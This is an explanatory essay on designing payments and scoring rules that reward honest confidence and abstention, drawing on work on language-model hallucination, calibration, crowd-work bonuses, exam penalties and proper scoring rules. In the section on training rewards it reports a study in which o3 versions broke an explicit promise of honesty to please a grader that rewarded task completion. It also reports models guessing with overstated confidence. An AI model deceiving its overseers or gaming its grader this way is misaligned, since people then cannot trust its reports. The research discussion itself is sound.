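# Designing payments and scores that make predictors report honest confidence and abstain when unsure

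## Why predictors guess, and what an incentive can change

A predictor, or forecaster, is a person or machine that gives an answer, or a probability, for something that can be checked later. Predictors include weather services, doctors, airlines that forecast delays, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who rely on a prediction usually want to know how sure the predictor is, and they would often rather hear "I don't know" than a poor guess. Whether a predictor tells them this depends partly on how it is rewarded for each kind of reply. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to set payments and scores so that the honest reply earns the highest reward, and AI researchers now apply their methods to training and grading language models.

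The usual way of marking a test rewards guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A predictor with a chance p of being right can expect p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p points from answering, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a predictor with no information about a stranger should guess the stranger's birthday, because a guess earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

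Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove the general version as their Observation 1. They consider a test-taker who is unsure which answers the grader will accept and assigns a probability to each possible grader. Every grader gives 0 to all forms of "I don't know" and 1 to at least one other response from a finite list of plausible ones. The responses' probabilities of being accepted therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. That response has a higher expected score than any abstention, whatever the test-taker believes about the graders. The argument requires a right answer on the list, so it does not apply where "nobody can tell" is the correct reply and the grader accepts it.

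Observation 1 concerns the reply that would maximise a score, so it doesn't establish how far any actual model guesses for that reason. Kalai and colleagues also trace false answers to the first stage of training. In that stage, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and some facts in the text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but developers compare models by accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, and most popular tests give no credit for declining.

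### Confidence, abstention and what a scheme asks for

A predictor's confidence, q, is its stated chance of being right. The true probability, p, is its actual chance of being right. A predictor is honest when q equals its own belief, which may be far from p. Accuracy scoring ignores q, and a wrong answer incurs no penalty whether the predictor stated 99% confidence or 5%.

Abstention means declining to answer. A predictor's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is its error rate on those questions. Kalai and colleagues give figures for two OpenAI models, both since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined the rest, so its coverage was 36.8% and its selective risk about 57%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so its coverage was 97.4% and its selective risk about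 79%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, by 4.6 percentage points, but its share of wrong answers was 56 points higher.

A scheme is incentive compatible if the report the designer wants is also the one that maximises the predictor's expected reward, so whether a scheme qualifies depends on what the designer wants. Accuracy scoring is incentive compatible for designers who want a best guess on every question, as some do. Other designers want answers only above some threshold t, the confidence at which answering becomes worth more than abstaining. Accuracy scoring is not incentive compatible for them, because it sets t to zero.

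### Right on average, wrong for one flight

Calibration is the usual test of stated probabilities. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, about 80% of those with an 80% forecast, and so on for every value. Calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together, and it gives little assurance to any one person.

*A Mechanism Design Alternative to Individual Calibration*, a blog post from Stefano Ermon's group at Stanford, gives the example of Alice, who can buy a $100 plane ticket to a conference that is worth $200 to her. She gains $100 if the flight is on time, but if it is late she misses the conference and loses $100. The airline forecasts a 30% chance of delay, so she expects to gain 0.7 × $100 − 0.3 × $100 = $40. Of all the flights given that forecast, 30% were late. But 40% of those from San Francisco were late, and Alice is flying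 from there, so her expected gain is really $20. If the other half of the flights left from New York, 20% of those were late, so the forecast was right on average but too low for San Francisco and too high for New York. The 40% is itself an average over different times of day and kinds of weather, so the delay risk on Alice's own flight could be above 50%. In that case she should stay at home, but she couldn't tell that from the airline's record.

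Jessica Hullman writes on a Columbia University statistics blog that calibration is enough for someone who has only the forecast, because they cannot do better than act as if it were true. But Alice also knows her airport, and a doctor who has examined the patient may know things that the model's data do not contain. A calibrated model can also give useless answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrong and reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error.

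### Why nobody can usually promise more

Alice wants individual calibration, where each forecast matches the true probability of that case. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) explains that a forecaster usually cannot learn that probability, because estimating it from frequencies takes many identical cases and a particular flight leaves only once.

A predictor can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, but the result depends on which cases it treats as similar. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer estimating a customer's chance of dying within a year. The insurer can look up the death rate among women of her age, or only those with high blood pressure, or narrow the group further by weight, job and vaccinations. Each group has a different rate, and a group narrow enough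 to match her exactly has too few members for a reliable estimate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem.

Roth and colleagues also describe two worlds. In one, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In the other, God chose at random, before the start of time, which days would be wet and which dry, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 1. Nobody could tell from weather records which world they were in, yet a forecast of 50% is exactly right every day in the first world and off by a half every day in the second. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the general point that we cannot tell from outcomes alone whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 or lie somewhere between.

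Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, prove a theorem along these lines for forecasters that predict a quantity, such as a temperature, and always give the same forecast for the same case. The theorem concerns an inspector who examines a finite set of data and a forecaster, and sometimes passes the forecaster as individually calibrated. If exact cases never repeat, there is always another possible source of data for which the same forecaster is badly wrong on practically every case and the inspector passes it at least as often. A learning method that guaranteed individual calibration could serve as such an inspector, so no such method exists. Zhao and colleagues avoid this result by adding randomness to the forecasts, but averaging the random forecasts removes the individual calibration, and a useless forecaster can have it too, so I don't think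 it helps Alice much.

For yes-or-no outcomes, asking for a range instead of a single number does not restore the guarantee. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, considers intervals that must contain a new case's true probability, say, 90% of the time, whatever process produced the data. She proves a lower limit on their average width that does not shrink as data accumulate. If every flight had a 30% chance of delay, her formula would give an average width of at least 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the data covered a hundred flights or a million.

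These results all concern guarantees made without assumptions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that guarantees on average over a population are still possible. A forecaster who can assume that similar cases have similar probabilities can give stronger guarantees, but Zhao and colleagues object that such assumptions are hard to check and help less as the number of recorded features grows. Individual forecasts can still be challenged. Roth and colleagues show that if two models disagree widely, we can compare both with the observed frequency in the cases where they disagree. At least one model must fail this test, and correcting it reduces its error. Repeating this brings the models into agreement on nearly all cases, though they may agree on 50% even when each day's outcome was already fixed.

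A designer can still set payments, because no payment has to depend on p. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a way to judge forecasts against what happened without assuming that "true probabilities" exist. A designer can likewise ask for the predictor's real belief and settle the payment once the outcome is known. Zhao and Ermon also protect the user of a wrong forecast by having the forecaster back it with a bet.

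### Estimating, reporting and acting

Making a good estimate, reporting it honestly and acting on it are separate tasks. Suppose a predictor estimates that it has a 55% chance of being right on a question worth answering only above 75%. If it states 90%, it misreports its confidence. If it states 55% but answers anyway, it fails to act on its estimate. If it states 55% and abstains, but would have been right on 80% of such questions, it reports honestly and acts correctly on a bad estimate.

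An incentive directly affects only the reporting and the acting. A reward can't supply a birthday that the predictor has never come across. Incentives can also have indirect effects, since better pay may lead a human forecaster to gather more data, and training with rewards can alter a model's estimates along with everything else in it.

Language models can carry information about their own accuracy that their stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. A measure computed from the models' output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026)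 compares three ways a model can report confidence: the choice between "is" and "might", a numerical score, and "I don't know". Paying for an honest number doesn't directly control the wording.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain, and confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also altered the internal activity that tracks confidence. Raising this confidence signal made the model abstain less and lowering it made the model abstain more, which is good evidence that the signal drives the choice.

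Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, got a less encouraging result. They stated a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100 points, but the models kept answering almost everything, even where abstaining was plainly the better policy. The models' stated confidence was often much too high, but it was still useful. A simple external rule that abstained whenever that confidence fell below the threshold implied by the penalty reduced the losses of all ten models on the hardest test. The two studies need not conflict. In one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told their models to abstain below a given confidence, and the models did adjust, whereas a model that sees only a penalty has to work out the threshold itself. This may explain the different results, but it is a guess, because the studies also used different models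 and questions.

### What "incentive" means for a machine

A designer can apply an incentive to a machine predictor in four places, and the word changes its meaning from one to the next.

Money paid by the operator is an incentive in the ordinary sense. An airline that loses money on bad forecasts has a reason to improve its forecasting program, although the program itself has no motives. The airline's financial motive can also work against honesty, since, as Ermon Group notes, it might understate its delays to sell more tickets.

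A score can lead to models that guess even if the models are never exposed to it, because developers use it to choose between them. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimise such scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Versions that guess score higher, so developers keep them.

A reward in training changes the model directly. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out responses, a grader scores each one, and an update makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the finished model need not be trying to get reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and selecting for a thing need not produce something that pursues it. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness, but people mostly pursue other ends. On this view, rewarding honest confidence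 may produce a habit of honesty, or some other habit that earned the same reward.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests how far models aim at their grader's approval. The experiment took versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents about what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. An earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. This counts against treating Turner's argument as a general reassurance, at least for heavily trained models. It also matters for rewarding honest confidence, because a model that is honest by habit and one that is honest because it expects the grader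 to check can earn the same rewards throughout training.

Stakes written in the prompt are the weakest kind of incentive, because no payment or training update follows. They can change the model's answers only if earlier training has taught it to respond to stated scores.

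## Setting the penalty for wrong answers

Guessing pays under accuracy scoring because a wrong answer costs nothing, so the obvious repair is to take points away for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose L points and an abstention earn 0. A predictor with a chance p of being right can then expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

points from answering, against 0 from abstaining. Answering is better exactly when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A designer who starts from the threshold can turn the formula round and set L = t/(1 − t).

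Suppose the designer wants answers only above 75% confidence. The penalty is then 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A predictor with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 90% it can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 90% requires 9 and 99% requires 99.

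*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) credits the rule to C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper was about recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it.

Mistakes close to the threshold lower the score only slightly. The expected gain from answering is (p − t)/(1 − t), so with t at 75%, a predictor that answers when its chance of being right is 74% loses only 0.04 of a point on average. A predictor can therefore do well without estimating its chances very exactly, though it also has little incentive to get the close calls right. Large errors in self-assessment lower the score much more. If a predictor estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 60%, it will answer, expecting to gain 0.6 of a point, and will lose 0.6 on average.

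### Paying for abstention instead

A designer can get the same behaviour without any penalty, because adding a constant to all three scores, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the best choice unchanged. For example, if a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3, adding 3 gives 4, 3 and 0, and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. The score for abstaining now equals the confidence threshold, so a predictor should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.75.

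Kalai and colleagues use this version in their instructions to language models because it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer when it is more than 75% sure. Ravikumar points out that any set of scores for right answers, abstentions and errors reduces to this form if a right answer earns more than abstaining and abstaining earns at least as much as an error. The designer then only has to choose the threshold.

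The best policy on each question is the same in both versions, but the questions carry different weights, so the two versions can rank predictors differently on a test that mixes thresholds. With penalties, one error on a question with a 90% threshold cancels nine right answers, so a few such questions can dominate the total. Every question is worth between 0 and 1 with abstention rewards.

People may also react differently to the two wordings. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Someone who weighed a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one would treat a penalty of 3 as a penalty of 6, and would answer only when at least 86% sure. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* applies the theory to exams and examines how the way a scoring rule is framed affects people's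 willingness to guess.

### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on the costs of an error and an abstention. For example, suppose that when a program that reads invoices abstains, a clerk reads the invoice instead, which costs $2, and that an unnoticed error costs the company $20. If the program's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p) × $20 on average, which is below $2 when p is above 90%. In general, if right answers cost nothing, the threshold t = 1 − (cost of abstaining ÷ cost of an error). If an error cost only $5, the threshold would fall to 60%, and if it cost less than the clerk, the program should answer every time.

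Designers can easily overlook the harm of abstaining. If they consider only how bad an error would be, they will set the confidence threshold too high, and the predictor will abstain when an answer with 70% confidence would have helped the user. The harm depends on what the user can do next, and is small if a specialist is in the next room but large if there is nobody else to ask.

A single confidence threshold works poorly when wrong answers harm some users more than others. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. Suppose a wrong answer should lose 1 point for one user and 9 points for another, which implies thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the designer compromises on 75%. When the predictor is 60% sure, it abstains, and the first user misses an answer with an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 1 =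 0.2 points. When it is 80% sure, it answers, and the second user's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point. The compromise is wrong for the first user whenever the predictor's confidence is between 50% and 75%, and for the second whenever it is between 75% and 90%.

The ranking of predictors also depends on the threshold. Ravikumar re-scored published results for eight older language models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy, with 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point, it dropped to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1% right but declined three-quarters of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first both on accuracy and with a penalty of 1, but fell to fifth with a penalty of 2. A program that declined every question would have scored 0 and beaten all eight models at both penalties. A model scores above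 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher than the threshold, and the highest such accuracy among the eight was 47%.

These models had no information about a penalty, so the rankings show how well their existing behavior happened to suit each threshold. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the one that matches how harmful a wrong answer would be for them. Alternatively, the predictor can state a probability and each user can apply their own threshold to it, which requires a score for stated probabilities.

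Even a well-chosen threshold can leave some groups with fewer answers. Ravikumar gives the example of a model with too little knowledge to answer medical questions in Swahili. Abstaining is right in this case, but an average over all languages would hide how often Swahili speakers get no answer. Ravikumar suggests reporting each group's abstention rate alongside its accuracy on attempted questions of similar difficulty. This would help distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that abstains more for some groups on questions that are no harder.

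### Double or Nothing

Penalties are hard to use when the predictor is a paid worker, because the employer usually cannot take money back. Researchers who hire people online to label data for machine learning face this problem. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small sums, lets employers pay bonuses but not impose fines. Paying the same amount for every completed task gives workers a reason to answer questions they know nothing about, and some workers, whom researchers call spammers, answer everything at random.

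The employer can hide a few check questions, to which it already knows the answers, among the others and base the bonus on those. An abstention reward involves no fines, but it also pays workers who contribute nothing. Suppose there are three check questions, the threshold is 50% and the largest bonus is 80 cents. Each right answer adds 26.7 cents, each skip adds 13.3 and each error adds nothing. Workers then have a reason to skip when they are less than 50% sure, but they can also earn 40 cents by skipping every question, or an average of 40 cents by guessing at random between two options.

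In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) calculate a worker's bonus by multiplying instead of adding. The bonus starts at a small amount. Each right answer to a check question multiplies it by 1/t, where t is the confidence threshold. A skip leaves it unchanged, and any wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold of 50% and three check questions, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, up to 80 cents. A worker who gets two right and skips one earns 10 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 40 cents.

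| Result on the three check questions | Adding (cents) | Double or Nothing (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 80 | 80 |
| Two right, one skipped | 66.7 | 40 |
| Two right, one wrong | 53.3 | 0 |
| One right, two skipped | 53.3 | 20 |
| Three skipped | 40 | 10 |
| One wrong, two skipped | 26.7 | 0 |
| Random guesses between two options (average) | 40 | 10 |

A worker deciding whether to answer one question expects some bonus M from all the others. If they skip it, they still expect M. If they answer, they have a chance p of getting M/t and otherwise get nothing, so they expect M × p/t. This is more than M exactly when p is above t. The worker doesn't know which questions are checks, but this holds whichever ones they are, so the best policy is to treat every question as if it counted.

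The argument assumes that the worker's chances of being right on different questions are independent, and can fail otherwise. Suppose two check questions depend on the same fact, so the worker will get both right or both wrong, and the worker is 40% sure of that fact. Answering one question multiplies the expected bonus by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is worse than skipping it. Answering both multiplies it by 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the worker does best by answering both, even though 40% is below the 50% threshold. An employer can reduce this problem by choosing check questions that have little to do with one another.

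#### Why the rule has to be so harsh

Shah and Zhou show that taking away the whole bonus for one error follows from a much milder requirement, which they call the "no-free-lunch" axiom. Under this axiom, a worker who attempts at least one check question and gets every attempted one wrong must receive the minimum payment. They prove that, for a given threshold and maximum payment, Double or Nothing is the only incentive-compatible rule that satisfies the axiom.

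The proof begins with a worker whose confidence is exactly t. This worker must be indifferent between answering and skipping, since otherwise someone slightly above or below the threshold would make the wrong choice. Whatever happened on the other questions, therefore,

t × (pay if right) + (1 − t) × (pay if wrong) = (pay if skipped).

Under the axiom, a worker with one wrong answer and two skips gets no bonus. If we replace one of the skips with an answer, the equation requires the weighted average of the two possible payments to be zero as well. Payments cannot be negative, so both must be zero, even when the new answer is right. Repeating this step shows that any result containing an error pays nothing. For results without errors, the equation simplifies to t × (pay if right) = (pay if skipped), so each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1/t.

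An employer who wants a gentler penalty must therefore give up the axiom and pay something to a worker whose attempted answers were all wrong. The employer also can't go further than the axiom and pay nothing to people who skip every question, because someone below the threshold on all of them would then have nothing to lose by guessing. The 10 cents at the bottom of the range makes skipping worthwhile for that person. Shah and Zhou also prove that, among all incentive-compatible rules with the same maximum, theirs pays the least to people who skip everything or answer at random.

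They extend the rule to several levels of confidence. In one task, workers judged whether each of 21 photographs of bridges showed the Golden Gate Bridge. An "absolutely sure" answer to a check question raised the bonus by 50% if right and cancelled it if wrong. A "moderately sure" answer raised it by 40% if right and halved it if wrong. A worker who wanted the highest average bonus would skip a question when less than about 56% confident, choose "moderately sure" up to about 83%, and choose "absolutely sure" above that.

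#### The experiments

Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks, including naming dog breeds, matching flags to continents and transcribing blurry text. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment for each right answer on the check questions, 35 used a form with an "I'm not sure" button and the multiplying bonus, and 35 used the version with confidence levels. The experiment had 945 worker-task pairs in total.

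The error rate on attempted questions was much lower with either multiplying bonus than with ordinary pay. Average payments were similar across the three schemes, and in most tasks the multiplying bonuses cost less. Workers who skip hard questions would be expected to make fewer errors on the ones they attempt, so it is more useful to compare the final labels. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random and took a majority vote on each question. The majority votes of workers with the "I'm not sure" button had fewer errors in most cases, and at most half as many in many cases.

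This is good evidence that the skip button and the multiplying bonus together improve data, but weaker evidence for the multiplying rule itself. The workers with ordinary pay had no skip button, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the button from the effect of the bonus. A fourth group with the button and additive payments would have made that possible. Shah and Zhou also admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with 95% of their work approved, which probably kept out many of the spammers the rule is meant to deter. They call their results preliminary. They doubt that people who use a scheme only a few times, for small sums, will follow its logic exactly, and they expect its guarantees to matter once workers have had time to look for ways to game it.

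#### The price of one slip

Careful workers risk losing their entire bonus under this rule. The dog-breed task had seven check questions, and the bonus started at 0.78 cents and doubled with each correct check answer, up to about a dollar. A worker who is 95% sure of every answer should answer everything, and has a 0.95⁷ ≈ 70% chance of getting all seven checks right. In the other 30% of cases, the worker loses the bonus, perhaps through one misplaced click, and keeps only the fixed payment of 5 cents. Shah and Zhou write that adding check questions makes payments less variable, but for this worker the first few would make them more variable, since with a single check question the risk of losing the bonus would be only 5%.

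They answer that workers do tens or hundreds of such tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. That is reasonable for regular workers paid in cents, but less convincing for someone who does the job once, or for larger payments.

People who dislike risk will also skip too often. Suppose a worker values money by its square root, so that four times as much money feels only twice as good. When a right answer doubles the bonus, the bonus becomes only about 1.41 times as valuable to this worker, so answering is attractive only above 71% confidence instead of 50%. Shah and Zhou show how to correct for this. For this worker, each right answer must quadruple the bonus, so the payments for zero, one, two and three right answers with no errors become 1.25, 5, 20 and 80 cents. The correction works only if the employer knows how each worker values money, and employers rarely know this.

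### What exam penalties do to people

Schools and universities have been taking marks away for errors for much longer. For many years the SAT, the American college admissions test, gave 1 point for a right answer and took away a quarter of a point for a wrong one on questions with five options. The penalty formula puts the threshold at 0.25/1.25 = 20%, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. Examiners call this method formula scoring. On average, a blind guess earns nothing under it, and a guess that draws on some knowledge earns more.

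Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) conclude in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that on such exams, a candidate who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. Yet the instructions usually discourage guessing. Candidates who follow them, or who fear losing marks, miss points that bolder candidates with the same knowledge gain. *Shut Up And Guess*, a forum post, describes a true/false exam that deducted half a point for each error. Guessing blindly on thirty questions would gain a student 7.5 points on average, with only about a 2% chance of losing points overall, but some students still refused to guess.

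In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, Baldiga (2012) measured who skips questions and tried to find out why. She gave 406 people 20 four-option history questions from practice papers for the SAT subject tests. Some people lost nothing for a wrong answer, and others lost a quarter of a point. Even with the penalty, a blind guess was worth 0.06 of a point on average, and a guess between two remaining options was worth 0.375, so answering every question gave the highest expected score.

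Without a penalty, all but one of the participants answered every question. With a penalty, men skipped 2.0 questions on average and women 3.7. When Baldiga presented the questions as an SAT, those averages fell to 1.1 for men and 2.0 for women. Participants later had to answer all 20 questions and state their confidence, under payments that made honest reporting the best strategy. Men got slightly more right, 12.7 against 11.9, but among people with the same knowledge, women had still been more than twice as likely as men to skip a given question. Women's stated confidence was no lower than men's.

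Baldiga (2014), the published version of the study, finds that differences in attitude to risk explain less than half of the gap between men and women in skipped questions. To measure these attitudes, Baldiga offered each participant 20 gambles with the same stakes as the exam questions but with known odds, so that accepting a 75% gamble was like answering a question they were 75% sure of. People who turned down more gambles also skipped more questions, and those who skipped more scored significantly lower than others with the same knowledge.

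Rewarding abstention instead of penalising errors can still disadvantage girls and women. Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2021), in *Brave boys and play-it-safe girls*, analysed about 10,000 multiple-choice maths tests in which a blank earned 1 point on half of the questions and nothing on the other half, while a wrong answer always earned nothing. When blanks earned a point, girls and women left more of them than boys and men did, which lowered their marks and rankings. The difference in blanks was largest among older and more able participants. Based on a follow-up survey, risk aversion appeared to be the main reason, with lower confidence playing a smaller part. Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a scoring rule can be gender-neutral only if it gives blanks and wrong answers the same score.

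The gender gap in skipping varies by subject and question difficulty. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, which uses records of Turkey's university entrance exam, finds that women skipped more than men in the quantitative track but not significantly more in the others. Among the quantitative students, the gap was wider in maths and on hard questions, while in literature men skipped more. Candidates' beliefs about their own ability in a subject explained part of the gap. A general dislike of risk therefore cannot fully explain it, and the people who skip too much in one subject may not be those who do so in another.

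Examiners disagree about whether to penalise wrong answers. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, penalties should make scores a more accurate measure of ability by removing some lucky guesses, but they put cautious candidates at a disadvantage. Budescu and Bar-Hillel favour counting only right answers. Everyone then has the same reason to guess, and the score depends less on a candidate's willingness to take risks or skill at judging odds. This makes sense for an exam, where nobody will act on the answers and the examiner wants only to compare candidates. It doesn't suit a hospital or an airline that will act on the answers, because it encourages guessing when unsure.

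For those users, Baldiga's results suggest a way around the difficulty. Men and women in her experiment reported similar confidence but made different decisions about when to answer. A designer could ask predictors for their confidence and apply the threshold to it, so that cautious and bold people's answers count on the same terms. This method requires honest confidence reports, which a penalty for wrong answers alone cannot secure. The penalty gives a predictor who is 76% confident the same reason to answer as one who is 99% confident, and gives neither a reason to reveal their confidence.

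## Choosing a scoring rule for stated probabilities

A scoring rule for stated probabilities converts a predictor's stated confidence, q, and the outcome into points. Suppose the predictor believes it has a chance p of being right. The rule is proper if stating q = p always gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. Under a strictly proper rule, a predictor that is 76% confident therefore does best, in expectation, by saying 76%.

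The most obvious rule is not proper. Suppose a predictor earns q points when it is right and 1 − q when it is wrong, so that stating 70% earns 0.7 or 0.3. Its expected score is

p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × q,

which changes in a straight line as q changes, so the best report is always at one end. A predictor should state 100% if p is above a half and 0% if p is below a half. Someone who is 70% sure can expect 0.58 points from saying so and 0.70 from claiming certainty.

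*A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example, in which somebody draws one ball at random from an urn holding a red, a green and a blue ball. If we add up the distances between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, as the straight-line rule does, a person who gives each colour a third has a total error of 4/3, while a person who gives every colour 0% has a total error of 1, whichever ball comes out. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that a score three researchers proposed for weather forecasts in 1999 resembles the straight-line rule and is also improper.

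### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Squaring the distance solves the problem. The Brier score, named after the author of a 1950 paper, is a loss of (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so lower is better. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The predictor's report affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The term p(1 − p) remains even when the report is honest, because the outcome is uncertain. If p is 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, stating 80% gives 0.22 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

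The logarithmic score is ln q if the answer is right and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. Both are zero or negative, and higher is better. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is positive when q is below p, zero at q = p and negative above it, so this rule is also strictly proper.

Infinitely many other proper scoring rules share the same structure. Each report q earns one score if the answer is right and another if it is wrong, so its expected score plotted against the belief p is a straight line. A predictor picks the report whose line is highest at its own belief. The highest points of all the lines form a convex (bowl-shaped) curve, and the rule is proper if the line for each q touches this curve at p = q.

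A designer can also build a proper scoring rule from any convex curve between p = 0 and p = 1. For a reported probability q, the score for a right answer is the height at p = 1 of the curve's tangent at q, and the score for a wrong answer is the tangent's height at p = 0. For the curve p², the tangent at q is 2qp − q², which gives 1 − (1 − q)² if right and −q² if wrong. This is the negated Brier score plus one point for right answers. The extra point doesn't affect which q is best, but it matters when a training reward also influences the choice of answer. If the curve has a straight stretch, all reports along it share a tangent and earn the same scores, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

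*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general result of this kind, which covered questions with finitely many outcomes. Savage developed the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to almost any type of forecast.

### A probability score as a set of answer-or-abstain decisions

Scores for stated probabilities are closely related to penalties for wrong answers. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). Multiplying both scores by 1 − t leaves the threshold unchanged and gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

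Now suppose a predictor states its confidence once, and we apply every threshold from 0 to 1 to it. Where q is above t, the predictor answers and receives 1 − t or −t. Where q is below t, it abstains. If the answer is right, the scores add up to

∫₀^q (1 − t) dt = q − q²/2,

and if it is wrong, they add up to −q²/2. Doubling them gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the Brier reward again.

This also shows why exaggeration lowers the expected score. A predictor that believes it has a 70% chance of being right but states 80% answers at thresholds between 70% and 80%, where it should abstain. At a threshold of 75%, for instance, it expects to lose 0.05 of a point. The losses across that range add up to 0.005, and doubling this gives 0.01, which equals the (q − p)² in the earlier proof.

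A designer who cares more about some thresholds can give them more weight in the sum. The resulting rule is always proper, and it is strictly proper if every range of thresholds has some weight. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that this method covers all proper scoring rules. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. If a predictor with belief t does best by reporting t, a tiny increase in its report must bring no expected gain. So t times the gain if right must equal (1 − t) times the loss if wrong, and the gain and loss are therefore in the ratio (1 − t) to t. Those are the stakes of an answer-or-abstain decision with threshold t, so the whole rule is a sum of the scores from such decisions.

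Choosing a scoring rule therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. Levinstein works out the weights for three common rules. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 99%. The spherical score gives the most weight to thresholds near 50%.

Levinstein suggests setting the weights according to how likely people are to face each decision based on the forecast and how much is at stake in it. Few decisions about rain depend on whether its chance is above or below 95%, so a rule for rain forecasts can concentrate on the middle of the probability range. For the chance that a house will burn down, the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal to someone buying insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million does not. No standard rule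 fits that pattern exactly. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) give an example in which the forecasts are 40% and 60% when the real frequencies of rain are 20% and 80%. Somebody who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing from these errors, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the real frequency.

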